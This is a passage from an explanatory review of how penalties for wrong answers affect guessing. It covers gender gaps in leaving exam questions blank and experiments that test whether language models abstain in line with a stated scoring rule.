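Baldiga gave another 304 people the same questions but deducted a quarter of a point for each error. Answering then raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 20%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right and gained a sixteenth of a point on average. Anyone who wanted the highest expected score should still have answered everything.

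Test-takers left about 11% of the questions blank. Some had first heard a description of the SAT subject tests, which many American college applicants took at the time, and these test-takers received their scores on the SAT's scale. Later, everyone had to answer all 20 questions under the same scoring rule.

| Setting | Average blanks out of 20: men | Women | Points gained when forced to answer: men | Women |
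|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history quiz | 2.00 | 3.68 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| Presented as an SAT | 1.06 | 2.04 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

When participants were forced to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% right, so each blank had lost them about 0.24 points on average. Seeing the questions a second time doesn't explain the gains, because people in the no-penalty groups did no better on their second attempt.

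Baldiga used the rest of the experiment to find out why women skipped more questions. A woman was more than twice as likely as a man to skip a given question even after allowing for whether each could answer it, so knowledge wasn't the main reason. To measure confidence, Baldiga offered to let a robot of random accuracy answer in the participants' place, and asked how accurate it would have to be for them to accept. People do best by stating their true confidence, as they do with the randomly drawn threshold that turns an abstention rule into a proper scoring rule. Men and women with the same knowledge stated about the same confidence.

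Men were more willing to take risks than women. Participants could accept or decline each of 20 gambles, which had stated chances of winning a point and otherwise lost a quarter of a point. On average, the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women. But a woman was about a third more likely to skip a question than a man with the same knowledge, confidence and willingness to gamble. The published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* concludes that risk preferences explain less than half of the gap.

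People were also more willing to answer a question than to accept a gamble with similar odds. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, although accepting it would have gained them an eighth of a point on average. When they were about 30% sure of an answer, both men and women skipped the question less than half the time. A model that estimates people's risk aversion from gambles would therefore predict too many skipped questions here.

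Baldiga suggests that women may find a wrong answer more embarrassing, while men may find it worse to admit that they don't know. In the formula for the answer threshold, the first feeling would add a private amount to the error penalty and the second to the non-response penalty. But a fixed dislike of errors can't be the whole explanation. If it were worth more than a third of a point, people would leave questions blank rather than guess blindly among four options even when the official penalty was zero, and only one person did so. A deduction, however small, may itself make errors feel worse.

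In an earlier pilot, 66 people received a flat fee and could mark "I don't know, but my guess is" before filling in an answer. Women used this option nearly twice as often as men. When their pay didn't depend on the score, many of them were willing to guess but wanted to label the answer as a guess.

### Rewarding a blank

*Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) studies about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. In half of each test, a blank scored the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold for answering was zero. In the other half, a blank earned points, which raised the threshold above zero. Everyone faced both rules, so the comparison doesn't depend on having two similar groups.

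Even when blanks earned nothing, girls left 0.17 standard deviations more questions blank than boys. Rewarding blanks widened the gap by another 0.14 standard deviations, and girls lost about ten more places in the ranking. In a later survey, girls reported lower confidence and more aversion to risk than boys, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel identify risk aversion as the main factor.

They conclude that a gender-neutral scoring rule has to treat errors and omissions alike. Their results suggest that this narrows the gender gap but doesn't close it, since over half of the total difference was present under the symmetric rule.

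In theory, rewarding blanks can be equivalent to penalising errors, since adding the same number of points to every outcome doesn't change the threshold for answering. It is less clear whether people treat the two versions alike. According to Baldiga, Krawczyk (2011) framed microeconomics test questions as either a chance to gain or a risk of loss and found no effect on how many students answered. In a later experiment, Espinosa and colleagues did find differences between rules that penalise errors and rules that reward skipping, which they attributed to risk aversion.

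### Turkey: estimating caution from exam scores

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss*, measured caution in an exam with far higher stakes: Turkey's 2002 university entrance exam, after which only about a third of all candidates won a place. They used a random sample of about 10% of the candidates and concentrated on about 40,000 who had specialised in social science. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a quarter and a blank scored zero. With five options per question, the threshold was 20%, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right, so any real knowledge made answering worthwhile.

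The data contain each student's total on each test but not the individual answers, so Akyol and colleagues inferred blanks from the pattern of scores. Each test had 45 questions, and getting a question wrong instead of right lowered the score by 1.25 points. A student who answers every question can therefore score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on down to −11.25. A student who leaves one blank can score 44, 42.75, 41.5 and so on. The actual scores showed tall spikes at the first set of values, so many students had answered every question.

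To turn the height of the spikes into a measure of caution, Akyol and colleagues built a model of how students decide:

- The student gets an impression of how plausible each of the five options is. In abler students, the right option stands out more clearly from the wrong ones.
- The student converts these impressions into probabilities that add up to one.
- If the likeliest option has a probability above a personal cutoff, the student picks it. Otherwise the student leaves a blank.

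They then simulated exams and looked for the abilities and cutoffs that best reproduced the real scores. The spikes are very sensitive to the cutoff. For a student of about median ability, almost all the likely scores fall on the spikes at a cutoff of 22.5%, but the spikes nearly vanish at 30%.

The estimated cutoffs for stronger candidates were around 25% for men and 26% for women, so both were only slightly more cautious than someone maximising their expected score. The difference between men and women was statistically significant except in the groups with the lowest and highest predicted scores.

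Caution this mild also loses few points, since someone who skips a question they have a 24% chance of getting right gives up 0.05 points on average, about a fifth of what a typical blank lost in Baldiga's experiment. Turkish candidates prepare extensively for the exam and know its rules well, which may explain why they behaved so much more like score-maximisers than Baldiga's participants. Part of the difference may also come from the methods. Baldiga watched people skip questions and then checked whether they could have answered them, whereas the Turkish cutoffs depend on the model being right.

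For simplicity, the model assumes that all questions are equally hard and that nobody skips a question for lack of time. But the exam allowed 180 minutes for 180 questions, and a student who ran out of time would look cautious in this model. This is less of a worry for social science students, because most of them ignored the maths and science papers and could spend that time on the other papers.

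### Where the gender gap disappears

Penalties don't always disadvantage women. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment with over 500 undergraduates in a microeconomics exam at a Spanish university. The experiment randomised which questions carried a penalty for each student. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on the penalised ones. Risk-averse students answered differently but didn't score lower overall.

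This can be reconciled with Baldiga's findings, because aversion to risk lowers a score only when people skip questions they had a good chance of getting right. If they skip questions on which they would have been guessing almost blindly, as the Turkish students seem to have done, they lose almost nothing.

In a field experiment, *Concepts and Calculations* (Gioia, 2024) found that under a penalty, women skipped more questions that involved a calculation than men did. Women answered more of the questions that asked whether a statement about a concept was true, even though the material was the same.

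*Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* finds a similar pattern in Turkey's admissions test. Women on the quantitative track skipped significantly more questions than men, especially in maths and on harder questions, but skipped fewer in literature. There was no significant difference on the other tracks. This seems to conflict with Akyol and colleagues, who found women more cautious on the social science track. Both results can hold if a cutoff one percentage point higher produces too few extra blanks to detect by counting. Akyol and colleagues also deliberately avoided maths because they thought a student either solves a maths problem or has no idea, in which case blanks are weak evidence of attitudes to risk.

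These results cast doubt on the idea that women are generally reluctant to guess. They fit better with the idea that caution depends on how people see themselves in a particular subject, though researchers disagree about whether confidence is involved. Gioia finds that confidence helps explain some of the differences, while Baldiga found no gap in confidence. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2021) argues that women who answer "do not know" in tests of financial knowledge are responding as any risk-averse person should, not out of fear of answering.

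### Do penalties make exams more accurate?

Supporters of penalties want to remove luck from the score. Suppose a student knows the answers to 25 of 45 questions and has no idea about the other 20, each with five options. Without a penalty, she should guess all 20. She will get four right on average, but two or six would not be unusual, so two students with identical knowledge can easily finish several places apart. If a penalty leads both to leave those 20 blank, they get the same score.

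The penalty helps only if it leads people to leave questions blank. If everyone answers all 45 questions, a quarter-point deduction turns r right answers into 1.25r − 11.25 points, which doesn't change the ranking. The standard penalty of 1/(k − 1) gives a blind guess an expected gain of zero, so only people who are indifferent, dislike risk or misjudge their chances leave blanks. Those blanks remove luck from the scores, but they also make the scores depend on temperament.

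Baldiga objects to this because she thinks a score should depend only on what a candidate knows. In her experiment, it also depended on how many questions the candidate left blank. Among people who got the same number of questions right when forced to answer, women scored nearly half a point lower than men on the 20-question test and ranked almost five places lower.

According to Akyol and colleagues, Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010) answered this objection by simulating students with different abilities and attitudes to risk. They found that the penalty that makes scores reflect knowledge most closely is relatively high. A high penalty disadvantages cautious students, but in the simulations this effect was small compared with the luck the penalty removed from scores. This was especially true among able students, who are less often undecided between options and so have fewer chances to be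 too cautious.

Akyol and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their Turkish estimates. In their simulation, removing the penalty raised women's share of the top 5% of scores from 39.9% to 40.2%. They estimate that differences in attitudes to risk explain about a tenth of men's over-representation in that group.

That is a small effect, but the existing penalty also improved accuracy only slightly. In the simulations, the exam selected students of almost the same ability with and without it. Quadrupling the penalty to a full point led the exam to select abler students. To match that result under the existing rule, the exam would have needed 70 questions in each section instead of 45.

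A full-point penalty raises the threshold to 50% and magnifies differences in caution. To predict how students would respond, Akyol and colleagues assume that each student has a constant dislike of risk, which they infer from the student's current cutoff. Applying this method to cutoffs of 25% and 26% gives the following.

| Points lost for an error | Threshold for the highest expected score | Man with a 25% cutoff today | Woman with a 26% cutoff today |
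|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 64% |

Both would now skip questions they had a 60% chance of getting right, losing an average of 0.2 points on each. The exam would also no longer measure partial knowledge, because a student who can narrow every hard question down to three options would leave the same blanks as one who knows nothing about them.

This research supports only harsh penalties, and that support rests on simulations. Baldiga's evidence gives some reason to doubt the simulations. With a quarter-point penalty, her participants skipped questions that they could answer correctly 39% of the time, which is far more caution than the Turkish model includes. She also collected a little data with a full-point penalty, and men's behaviour varied much more than it did with the smaller penalty. If real students vary in this way, a harsh penalty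 would add more noise from differences in temperament than the simulations allow for.

The size of the unfairness is also in dispute. Tannenbaum (2012) studied the SAT when it still had a penalty and attributed up to 40% of the gender gap in scores to differences in attitudes to risk, about four times the Turkish figure. He estimated risk aversion using the SAT's larger deductions for errors on questions with fewer options. Akyol and colleagues call the study flawed because its method assumes that the number of options affects strong and weak students alike. When they simulated two groups with the same attitude to risk but different abilities, the method produced a false difference in risk aversion. This is a serious objection to the 40% estimate, but it doesn't show that the Turkish figure of a tenth applies to the SAT, whose students differ from Turkey's and prepare differently.

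Estimating ability from right answers alone can also mislead researchers. Akyol and colleagues give the example of two people taking an 80-question test. One answers 20 questions and gets 10 right, and the other answers 40 and gets 20 right. Counting right answers out of 80 makes the second look twice as able, though both got half of their answers right. The same can happen in surveys. Baldiga cites Mondak and Anderson (2004), who found that 20–40% of the gender gap in political knowledge arises because men more often give an uninformed answer where women mark "don't know".

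Elimination testing lets students show partial knowledge by crossing out the options they believe are wrong, instead of gambling on a single answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares this method with negative marking. With elimination testing, the share of answers left blank was about 5 percentage points lower on average, and the share of students who left at least one blank was about 28 points lower. Average grades didn't rise, but that is acceptable for an exam board, since the aim is to measure knowledge better and not to raise marks.

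### Stakes and time

Baldiga paid 50 cents per point, so a typical blank cost the participant about 12 cents. When the result matters more, people might take more care to maximise their score or become more cautious. Presenting the quiz as an SAT nearly halved the number of blanks for both men and women, and she found no evidence that it changed the gap between them. The drop in blanks hints that people take more care, but the SAT version didn't pay more, and it may just have reminded them of the familiar advice to guess once they can rule out an option.

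In Turkey, candidates needed 105 points to apply for a two-year course and 120 for a four-year one, so the incentives changed at those scores. Candidates whose school records predicted a score below 120 had lower cutoffs for answering than those predicted to score above it. Decision theory predicts this near a pass mark, because someone heading for a fail has little to lose from a wrong answer. Above 120, caution seemed to rise with the predicted score.

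Higher stakes seem to widen the gender gap in omitted questions in some exams. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* describes a university entrance exam in which some subjects count more than others. Women omitted more questions in the subjects that counted more, and the pattern appeared in male-dominated subjects such as physics and maths. This is better evidence than a comparison between two exams, because the same candidates faced both levels of reward. For Spain's 2019 exam for medical residents, Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) conclude that the women who would answer more questions if they behaved differently are probably not the top scorers. In Chile, by contrast, removing the penalty narrowed the gender gap in scores among the strongest candidates.

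*Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compares Chilean twins of different sexes, who share a home and family background. Each pair took a national test in 10th grade that had no effect on their education, and the university entrance test two years later. On the entrance test, boys' lead in maths was larger, and girls went from ahead to behind in language. The gaps in school grades did not shift this way over the same two years, so growing differences in learning are an unlikely cause. The study compares scores but not the number of questions left blank, so it is unclear whether girls guessed less on the entrance test or answered just as many questions and got more of them wrong.

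Much less is known about time pressure, because the main studies exclude it. Baldiga deliberately removed the time limit, expecting that a limit would lead people to leave more questions blank, particularly those who knew less. Baldiga was also unsure whether a limit would affect men and women differently. A tight limit also makes it hard to tell whether people left questions blank out of caution or because they ran out of time, as with the unreached questions in PISA.

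## Experiments that tell language models the scoring rule

The effect of a scoring rule is easier to isolate with language models than with exams, where researchers have to separate it from everything else that changed that year. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question under a dozen rules, and nothing carries over between runs. If the model's decisions follow the formula for the answer threshold, it should abstain more often as the penalty for errors rises.

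### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a test they call RiskEval. They told each model that a right answer earns 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. They varied λ up to 100 and also asked each model to state its confidence as a number. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard academic questions).

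A penalty of 10 sets the answer threshold at 91%, and a penalty of 100 sets it at 99%. Abstention rates barely changed across the whole range of penalties. The models' stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But with the same confidence, the models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose. On HLE, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched what the threshold implied for its stated confidence.

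Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves. They kept an answer if the model's stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ) and otherwise counted the question as an abstention. The table gives average scores for four of the models at penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ so that a large penalty doesn't outweigh the others. A model that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | HLE, model decides | HLE, threshold applied | GPQA, model decides | GPQA, threshold applied |
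|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

The gains are large, but on HLE all ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions rather than from picking out the right answers. GPT-5-nano got close to zero because its average confidence was only 51%, so few of its answers can have cleared the threshold. An external threshold can't filter out wrong answers given with high confidence, and many of Qwen3-Next-Thinking's got through because its average confidence was 94%.

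Overconfidence also distorts the measure of how well a model follows its own confidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions matched the threshold 49% of the time on HLE, nearly twice GPT-5-mini's rate. A model that reports near-certainty on every question will look consistent if it answers them all.

The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged answering. Wang and colleagues tried a second version that told the models to abstain if their confidence wasn't high enough, but abstention barely changed.

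Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 models before their training experiments. They used GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA (medical exam questions). The stated penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a control stated no penalty. The prompts offered "I don't know" as a reply and asked for an answer that maximises the expected reward. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions.

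On MedQA, the models never abstained in about 70,000 responses, although "I don't know" was one of the lettered options. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 25 points for each wrong answer, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses an average of 0.56 points per question by answering everything.

There were some exceptions on GPQA. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions in the control and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both increases were much too small. No model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right, so with a 99% threshold the models should have abstained on much more than a fifth of them.

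In some transcripts the model concluded that it should abstain and then answered anyway. Under a penalty of 5, V3 was given a question about two people's salaries that didn't say how much one salary had risen. It wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a total of $99,076.92, which Mohamadi and colleagues count as wrong. That total is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, so the answer key may be wrong. Conversely, under a penalty of 25, DeepSeek's R1 abstained on a sum about kittens because the wording might be ambiguous, although the natural reading gives 7 + 21 + 12 = 40.

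### One line that names abstention

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, by Dongsun Moon, tests separately whether a model treats abstaining as an available reply, whether it can estimate its chance of being right, and whether it compares that estimate with the threshold. Moon mainly tested 12 checkpoints, or saved training stages, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked them short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the form where the reward for abstaining equals the threshold (0.75 points at a 75% threshold, for example).

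In some runs he added a line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions with and without it.

| Model | No line: no rule | 50% | 90% | With line: no rule | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
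| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule rewards more abstention at higher thresholds. The models abstained much more with any threshold than with none, but the threshold's value made almost no difference.

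Abstention that is already at 93% can't rise much. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room to abstain more, but their abstention rose by only about 3 points.

A flat rate could also be a correct response if the model gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon accepts that this explanation fits much of what the checkpoints did once he added the line. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When he made it answer those 483, it got 32% right, so abstaining on all of them scored higher than answering all of them, though it withheld about 155 right answers.

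That defence doesn't work for the runs without the line. The model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one in 13.5% of cases on average, and in up to 40% for one checkpoint. No fixed belief about the answer can justify both decisions, though the experiment can't rule out that changing the threshold changed what the model believed.

Other changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold. At the 75% threshold, models abstained 24% of the time on average when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Average abstention was 55% with a line that allowed abstention without giving a threshold, and 9% with a request to keep the reply short, so the effect of the "I abstain" line doesn't come simply from asking for short replies.

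### Supplying the probability

If a model abstains at the wrong times because it can't judge its own answers, telling it how likely its answer is to be correct should help. Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, a stated chance (from 20% to 95%) that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain.

An answer with a 60%, 70%, 80% or 85% chance of being right is worth submitting at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. At chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, the best decision is the same under both thresholds. Moon measured how far the model's probability of submitting fell when he raised the threshold from 50% to 90%. He averaged the fall over the four chances where the decision should change and subtracted the average fall over the other three. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.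 The checkpoints averaged 0.037.

The scale is harsh because a model can be right about where the threshold lies and still score 0.22 if it responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as much as the probability Moon supplied, so the test doesn't isolate the comparison for them. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability but still hardly used the threshold.

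When the prompt left out the question and gave only the probability and the rule, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from between 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. They could make the comparison to some extent in the abstract, but not when they were shown one of their own answers.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. With the question shown, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, on 20 questions each. Abstention in these same two models rose by about 3 points when they had to judge their own answers.

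### A threshold outside the model

Like Wang and colleagues, Moon also tried taking the decision away from the model, but without relying on the confidence it stated. He made the model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". He used questions with known answers to convert that probability into an actual success rate, and kept the answer if that rate was above the threshold.

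With this method, the share of questions answered can't rise as the threshold rises. It was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints answered 7–9% at all three thresholds. The next table shows points per question above what always abstaining would earn.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line | External threshold | Answering exactly the questions it gets right |
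|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold has a clear advantage at 50%. At 75% the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% both methods score almost the same as never answering. The advantage at 50% probably comes from answering more questions, because Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when he compared the two methods on equal numbers of answers.

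These results used conversion rates from the same set of questions. Moon then applied the rates from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. At a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored less than it would have by always abstaining. It was also 0.071 points per question behind the "I abstain" line. When Moon applied the rates from PopQA to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 points at a threshold of 50%.

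This would be expected if answers with the same raw probability are right more often on TriviaQA. Suppose a raw 90% means an 80% success rate on trivia but only 50% on obscure facts. Someone who calibrates on trivia and sets a threshold of 75% will then let through answers about obscure facts that are right only half the time.
Applying the 75% threshold to the raw probability didn't solve the problem, since it earned 0.65 points per question, less than the 0.75 for always abstaining. Wang and colleagues found similar losses on HLE when they used unadjusted confidence. The conversion also needs enough data. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

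### Evidence of a partial response

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. According to Moon, the leading models they tested refused more often as the penalty grew, but adjusted less than the best policy required. The models chose better when the decision came on its own, or when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This agrees with Moon's finding that the comparison is easier without a question attached.

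Models can respond to an instructed confidence threshold and still apply it badly. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found large models abstaining more as the threshold rose. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have abstained only if it was less than 10% confident. Moon also describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

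Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining separately from the penalty for errors. I-CALM is a set of prompt instructions that states the payoffs, asks for confidence and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. The table shows results without the five principles on 14,267 PopQA questions, for a model the paper calls GPT-5 mini. A right answer always earned 1 point. The paper's appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier for this model, so it is unclear which model produced the figures.

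| Points lost for an error | Points for "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0% | 88% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 77% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 74% |
| 1 | not stated | 50% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

The thresholds in the first and fourth rows assume that an abstention with no stated score earns zero. Offering 0.2 points for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 11 percentage points when errors carried no penalty, and by 16 when each error lost a point. Raising the reward to 0.8 points cut the share by only another 3 or 4 percentage points. An error penalty without a reward had little effect, although it raised the threshold from 0% to 50%. The model also answered more often in the fourth row than in the second, even though the fourth row's threshold is 30 percentage points higher, so it was evidently responding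 more to the offer of a reward than to the threshold.

This helps to reconcile I-CALM with Moon's results, even though the threshold in his prompts was also the reward for abstaining. His prompts always offered a reward and changed only its size. Moon interprets the I-CALM figures as evidence that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. Wang and colleagues kept the score for abstaining at zero and varied only the penalty, the part of the rule that affected Zong and colleagues' model least.

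Extreme scoring rules make the pattern clearer. When abstaining earns 0.4 points, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but about 42% of the model's answers were wrong under both penalties. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%. Under that rule, "I don't know" earns 40 times as much as a right answer, so a model that maximized its score would never answer, but this model still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

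Zong and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which shouldn't affect any decision. The share of questions answered stayed between 64% and 69%. This is weak evidence that the model understood the rule, because a model that ignores the size of the numbers would pass the same test.

The first row of the table is the closest to a rule under which abstaining scores no better than an error. The model could only gain by answering, yet it abstained on 12% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini abstained on 30%. Some exam candidates also leave blanks when errors carry no penalty, but the models had more reason to abstain, because the prompt instructed them to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know and did not mention that this would earn nothing.

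GPT-5 mini used the threshold poorly, but its abstentions weren't random. After every "I don't know", the prompt asked for a best guess, so Zong and colleagues could check what the model had withheld. With 1 point at stake on each answer and 0.4 for abstaining, the model withheld 48% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Adding the five principles, with the payoffs unchanged, lowered the share of questions answered from 69% to 56% and the share of those answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%. This was a bigger shift than the model made when the reward quadrupled.

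### When every option is wrong

On an ordinary question, an experimenter can't see how confident a model is in its answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, by Kim and Jung, avoids this problem by offering only wrong options. They removed the right option from 1,118 maths questions. Their main measure counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run before the removal, so a wrong choice is hard to attribute to ignorance of the subject.

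The table shows how often three of the models picked a wrong option on such questions. In the first three columns, the instruction told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid, and only the penalty changed. In the last two, the penalty was 1 point and the instruction was different.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Scoring rule alone | Told to abstain if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
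| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, while mentioning that there might be no valid option cut Gemini 3 Flash's errors by more than two-thirds. The penalty result is weaker evidence that models are insensitive to penalties than it seems. A right answer was worth 4 points, so answering was better than abstaining whenever a model's confidence was above 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that has noticed that the right answer is missing should abstain under all three penalties, and one that is 90% sure of a wrong option should always choose it. Only a model whose confidence is between 11% and 33% has reason to change its decision when the penalty changes.

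The effect of the instruction suggests that the models were not considering the possibility, and a higher penalty doesn't supply that information. A general reminder about uncertainty was less effective than the instruction. It slightly helped GPT-5-mini but made GPT-4.1-mini worse, from 41.1% to 48.2%.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different models, and changed the stakes in different ways.

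| Study | Models tested with varying stakes | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning, Qwen3-Next-Thinking | Penalty up to 100 | Abstention almost flat |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | GPT-4o and 4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 17B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen 3 235B, Kimi K2 | Penalty from 1 to 100, and none | No abstention on MedQA; up to 16 points more on GPQA |
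| Moon | OLMo 2 and 3, Tulu 3, SmolLM3; also two 32B OLMo models, three Qwen models, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, Granite 3.3 8B | Threshold from 50% to 90%, with the "I abstain" line | −0.8 points on average in the 12 checkpoints; −0.6 to +4.8 in the others |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini | Reward from 0.2 to 0.8 | Abstention up by 4 points at most |
| Kim and Jung | GPT-5-mini and nano, GPT-4.1-mini and nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Penalty from 0.5 to 2 | Wrong choices changed by 1.5 points at most |

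Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of PopQA questions, while GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Capability may also matter. Moon notes that in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when he supplied the probability, and Kalai and colleagues saw abstention rise with the threshold in leading models. Many of the models in the table are small or low-cost versions. Kim and Jung also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which picked a wrong option on 10.2% and 19.4% of the questions they had reliably solved. They tested these two models at only one penalty, so the figures don't show how either model reacts when the penalty changes.

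GPT-4o behaved very differently from one study to another, so the choice of model can't fully explain the differences in abstention. At a threshold of 99%, it never abstained on MedQA but abstained on a fifth of GPQA questions. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, it abstained on nearly half the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Wording accounts for some of this, but listing abstention as a possible reply isn't enough, as the MedQA results show. Moon also told the model to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", while Mohamadi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, which gives a model time to settle on an answer. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every "I don't know", so the model could abstain and still answer. Baldiga gave people a similar option in a pilot, and many took it.

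A flat abstention rate is also weaker evidence that a model ignores the scoring rule when the task is easy. On GSM8K, the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested were right 85–96% of the time. At a penalty of 5, where the threshold for answering is 83% confidence, they should answer almost everything unless they can pick out their own mistakes. A model that follows the rule and one that ignores it therefore behave alike on GSM8K until the penalty is very high. On HLE, which is harder, they behave differently at much lower penalties.

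Finally, the studies don't all count the same replies as abstentions. Moon's main grader, a language model that judged what each reply amounted to, classed 20% of replies as abstentions under his original wording. A simpler rule that looks for a phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence would have counted 13%. It would have counted almost none for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which hardly ever said they were abstaining. To check the graders, Moon labelled a random sample of 240 replies without knowing which model had written them, and used a Claude model as a second rater. The language-model grader agreed with the final labels 97% of the time, and an automatic grader that used the first-sentence rule agreed 84% of the time. The choice of grader can also change a reply's score. V3's reply about the salaries contained "I don't know" in the format the prompt had asked for, then a number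 in the same format. A program that reads the first marked answer would record an abstention worth 0 points, while one that reads the last would record an error worth −5.

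## Training experiments: when the score becomes the reward

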